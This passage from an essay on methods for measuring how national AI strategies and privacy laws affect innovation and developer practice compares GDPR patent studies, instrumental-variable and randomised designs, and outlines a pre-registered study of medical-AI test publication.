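The match before the policy is less reassuring than it looks, because Desmet had only four years of data from that period, and a blend of nine countries can quite easily fit four points by chance.

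### Why the GDPR studies disagree

Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) used difference-in-differences instead in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*. They compared AI patents at the US patent office from 48 countries, about half of them EU members, between 2000 and 2019. They estimate that the GDPR cut AI patents in the affected countries by about 10%.

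| | Yoon and colleagues | Desmet | Tomić and Dragičević |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | All other countries in the sample | Blend from nine donors | Blend from 11 donors |
| Effect assumed to start | 2011 | 2018 | 2018 |
| Patents counted | AI | AI | Privacy technology |
| Difference in the EU | About −10% | +1.3 per million people | −4.6 points in share |

The starting date is probably the most important difference. Yoon and colleagues chose 2011, when the EU restarted its reform of data protection rules, because they expect inventors to react to an announcement. If they are right, Desmet matched the EU with its blend using years that the GDPR had already affected, so the blend would have reproduced part of the effect and hidden it. However, Yoon and colleagues also found an effect when they used 2016 or 2018 as the start, so the gap could be a slow divergence with another cause, such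 as the growth of Chinese AI. They checked this by leaving out the countries with the most people and the most patents, and report consistent results.

They also excluded Japan, South Korea and Switzerland because those countries' privacy laws were as strict as the GDPR. Japan makes up 30% of the synthetic EU in the study by Tomić and Dragičević. If strict privacy laws slow innovation, the synthetic EU is partly affected too, and comparing it with the real EU understates the harm.

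The result of the difference-in-differences study seems far more certain, with a *p*-value close to zero, but this is hard to reconcile with the power calculation. With 24 countries on each side and the same assumed variation, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 22% or more. The researchers used a Poisson model, which assumes that counts vary no more than random arrivals would. National patent counts vary much more, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

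### An EU test that includes the strategy

Tomić and Dragičević also come unusually close to testing a non-binding strategy. They counted 17 EU policy documents on AI from 2005 to 2023 and used the running total, along with a variable for the AI Act, to predict the number of EU patents in AI. The running total predicted patents well, and the AI Act variable did not improve the prediction. They conclude that inventors responded to the gradual signal from the 2018 strategy, the 2019 ethics guidelines and the 2020 consultation paper.

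This is weak evidence because a running total of documents can only rise, and AI patents were rising around the world in the same years. The estimate also implies that each extra document goes with about 60% more AI patents on top of the general trend, which is not believable as an effect. A simple check would be to test whether the EU's documents predict American patents equally well. If they did, the total would only be tracking the global AI boom.

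### A push from outside

Synthetic control doesn't solve the problem of governments adopting a policy because they expect an industry to take off. An instrumental variable, like UN Security Council membership in the study of AI standards, can help researchers study only the part of a policy that an outside push explains.

Baquié and colleagues used retaliation as an instrument in their study of industrial policies and patents, which covered 177 countries and 31 manufacturing sectors from 2009 to 2019. When politically distant countries protect their industries, a government tends to respond with protection of its own. The instrument for Brazilian chemicals, for example, is the number of new protectionist policies in other sectors of other countries, with more weight on countries that vote differently from Brazil in the UN General Assembly.

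Suppose the push leads a government to add half a policy per sector on average, and foreign patent filings in the sector rise by 0.7%. If the push affects filings only through the added policies, each added policy raises them by 0.7% / 0.5, or 1.4%.

Baquié and colleagues found an effect of this size on foreign filings, but it disappeared after two years. They suggest that foreign inventors filed sooner for inventions they already had. If so, researchers who looked only at the first year would have mistaken the earlier filings for new inventions, so a study of AI strategies should also follow developers for several years.

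The method has two limits that matter for AI. It measures only the effect of policies that governments adopted in retaliation, which may be less carefully targeted than others. The instrument was also too weak for policies aimed at infant industries, so the positive result for those industries, the one most relevant to AI, comes from ordinary regressions, which are more open to bias. The researchers reply that patenting showed no unusual trend before these policies, but a government could still have picked a young industry because it expected rapid growth.

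Good instruments for national AI strategies are hard to find. The EU's request that its members write strategies by mid-2019 pushed them to do so, but membership also brought research funding and, later, the AI Act. Rival countries' strategies would also fail as instruments, because they can draw researchers and companies away directly.

### Experiments on codes and guidance

Randomisation removes the need for such a push, because if a researcher chooses at random who sees a document, the two groups should differ only by chance.

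McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, did this with the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then chose between two actions, or "unsure", in 11 situations based on real dilemmas. One was whether to copy data to a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office.

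The code made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions in either group. In the data-copying case, 84% of professionals chose to stay late whether or not they had seen the code, so the code had little room to improve their answers.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect from the code. For a single question, the professional sample could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more. On collecting user data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the two options, against 46% of the others, and the students' answers differed in the same direction. This was one question of 11, so the difference may be chance. The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested only what the code added to a general appeal to ethics. It also measured what people said they would do rather than what they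 did. Earlier experiments in other fields gave mixed results, though several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

A later experiment, reported in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), measured what developers built. About 400 AI engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's performance in maths. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of bias and technical knowledge, and evaluated 8.2 million predictions. According to VentureBeat's *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, one group received a reminder and a short white paper on correcting for unrepresentative data. This is about as close as an experiment has come to testing a government guideline. Engineers with better training data built less biased algorithms and spent more hours on them, so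 a strategy that opened up good public datasets might change AI systems without changing developers' views.

Neither experiment covered a government document, and nobody appears to have tested an AI strategy this way.

### Sending guidance out at random

A government's strategy is public, but the government can randomly choose which developers to tell about the accompanying guidance. Suppose a ministry has a guide on testing AI systems and a register of 400 developers. It sends the guide to 200 of them, chosen at random, and invites them to a briefing. A year later, researchers count how many in each group have published test results. If about 20% would have published results anyway, this experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points between the groups.

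Some developers will ignore the letter, and others will find the guide online without being invited. Suppose 60% of the invited group and 10% of the rest read the guide, and 26% of the invited group and 20% of the rest publish test results. The letter, which serves as the instrumental variable, raised reading by 50 percentage points and publishing by 6. Reading the guide therefore raised publishing by 6/0.5, or 12 points, among those who read it because of the letter. This calculation fails if the letter also affects publishing in another way, for example by making companies think the ministry is watching them.

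If a ministry objects to leaving anyone out, it can contact every developer in random order, 100 every three months, and compare those already contacted with those still waiting. This suits a ministry with few staff to run briefings, but the comparison ends when the last group gets its letter. In either version, the ministry should randomize whole companies rather than individuals, because colleagues talk to each other.

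Lotteries could also help test larger policies. China's science ministry could have chosen its pilot zones by lottery from the cities that met its conditions, which would have given researchers a comparison group of cities with similarly strong AI industries.

### One complete study

Suppose a government announces that it will revise its AI strategy in 18 months and plans to recommend that developers of medical AI publish safety tests before releasing a product. Researchers should start their study before the first draft circulates, because developers may react to drafts.

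Researchers would first register a plan publicly. The plan would name one main outcome, the share of developers that publish tests before release, measured two years after the strategy appears. It would also give the smallest effect worth caring about, say 10 percentage points, and list any secondary outcomes so that nobody can pick the most flattering one later. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), a public registry entry for the experiment with AI engineers, shows that this is practical, although the entry appeared about five weeks after the experiment's start date.

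Next, researchers record what developers already do, using product documentation, published test reports and a confidential survey. Software repositories can also supply dated records that don't depend on memory. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao (2026) analysed 40,079 files of instructions that software projects give to AI coding agents and found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of them. Repositories normally keep old versions, so researchers could see whether such instructions changed after a strategy was published. They would still need evidence of the tests themselves, since it is unclear whether agents follow these instructions.

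The study also needs developers the recommendation doesn't address, such as makers of educational AI, and both kinds of developer in a similar country that isn't revising its strategy. The figures below are invented.

| Share publishing tests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI, revised strategy | 20% | 38% | +18 |
| Educational AI, revised strategy | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Medical AI, other country | 20% | 32% | +12 |
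| Educational AI, other country | 20% | 29% | +9 |

Medical developers gained 8 points more than educational developers at home and 3 points more abroad, so the strategy's estimated effect is 5 points. Subtracting the foreign difference removes the effect of anything that influenced medical AI everywhere, such as new demand from hospitals. If educational developers had also gained much more at home than abroad, the strategy might have influenced them too, even though it didn't address them, in which case 5 points would be too low.

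With 200 developers in each of the four groups, the 95% interval would run from about −4 to +14 points, and would be wider if shocks affect a whole country. That result would be inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and the 10 points the researchers set as worth caring about. With 600 in each group, the margin would shrink to about 5 points either way. Few countries have 600 makers of medical AI, so researchers might pool data from several countries that revise their strategies at different times. Adding a randomised mailing would test at least the part of the strategy that works by informing people.

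The researchers would also collect every draft of the strategy, every consultation reply and dated versions of the developers' policies, and check them for shared wording. Phrases that officials changed between drafts are the most useful. If a draft recommends "independent checks" and the final text recommends "external evaluation before clinical use", a company that adopts the second phrase in its policy a month later probably took it from the final text. If the phrase was already in the company's consultation reply, officials probably took it from the company.

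Finally, the researchers would use process tracing on ten medical developers, drawing five at random from those that started publishing tests and five from those that didn't. They should ask all the medical developers in advance to keep their drafts and minutes, since nobody yet knows which ones will be drawn.

The registered plan should also state which results would count against an effect:

- The whole interval lies below 10 points. An estimate of 1 point with a range from −4 to +6 would qualify, but a range from −4 to +14 would not.
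- Medical developers began to pull ahead before the first draft circulated.
- The companies' policies contained the recommended practice, or its wording, before any draft did.
- In most of the five cases where a developer started publishing tests, nobody involved in the decision had known about the recommendation.

The first result would show that the strategy had no effect large enough to matter on this practice within two years. The others would suggest that any difference between the groups had another cause. If the government announces a binding law on medical AI during the study, the researchers will also have to rule out the possibility that developers changed their practice in anticipation of the law.
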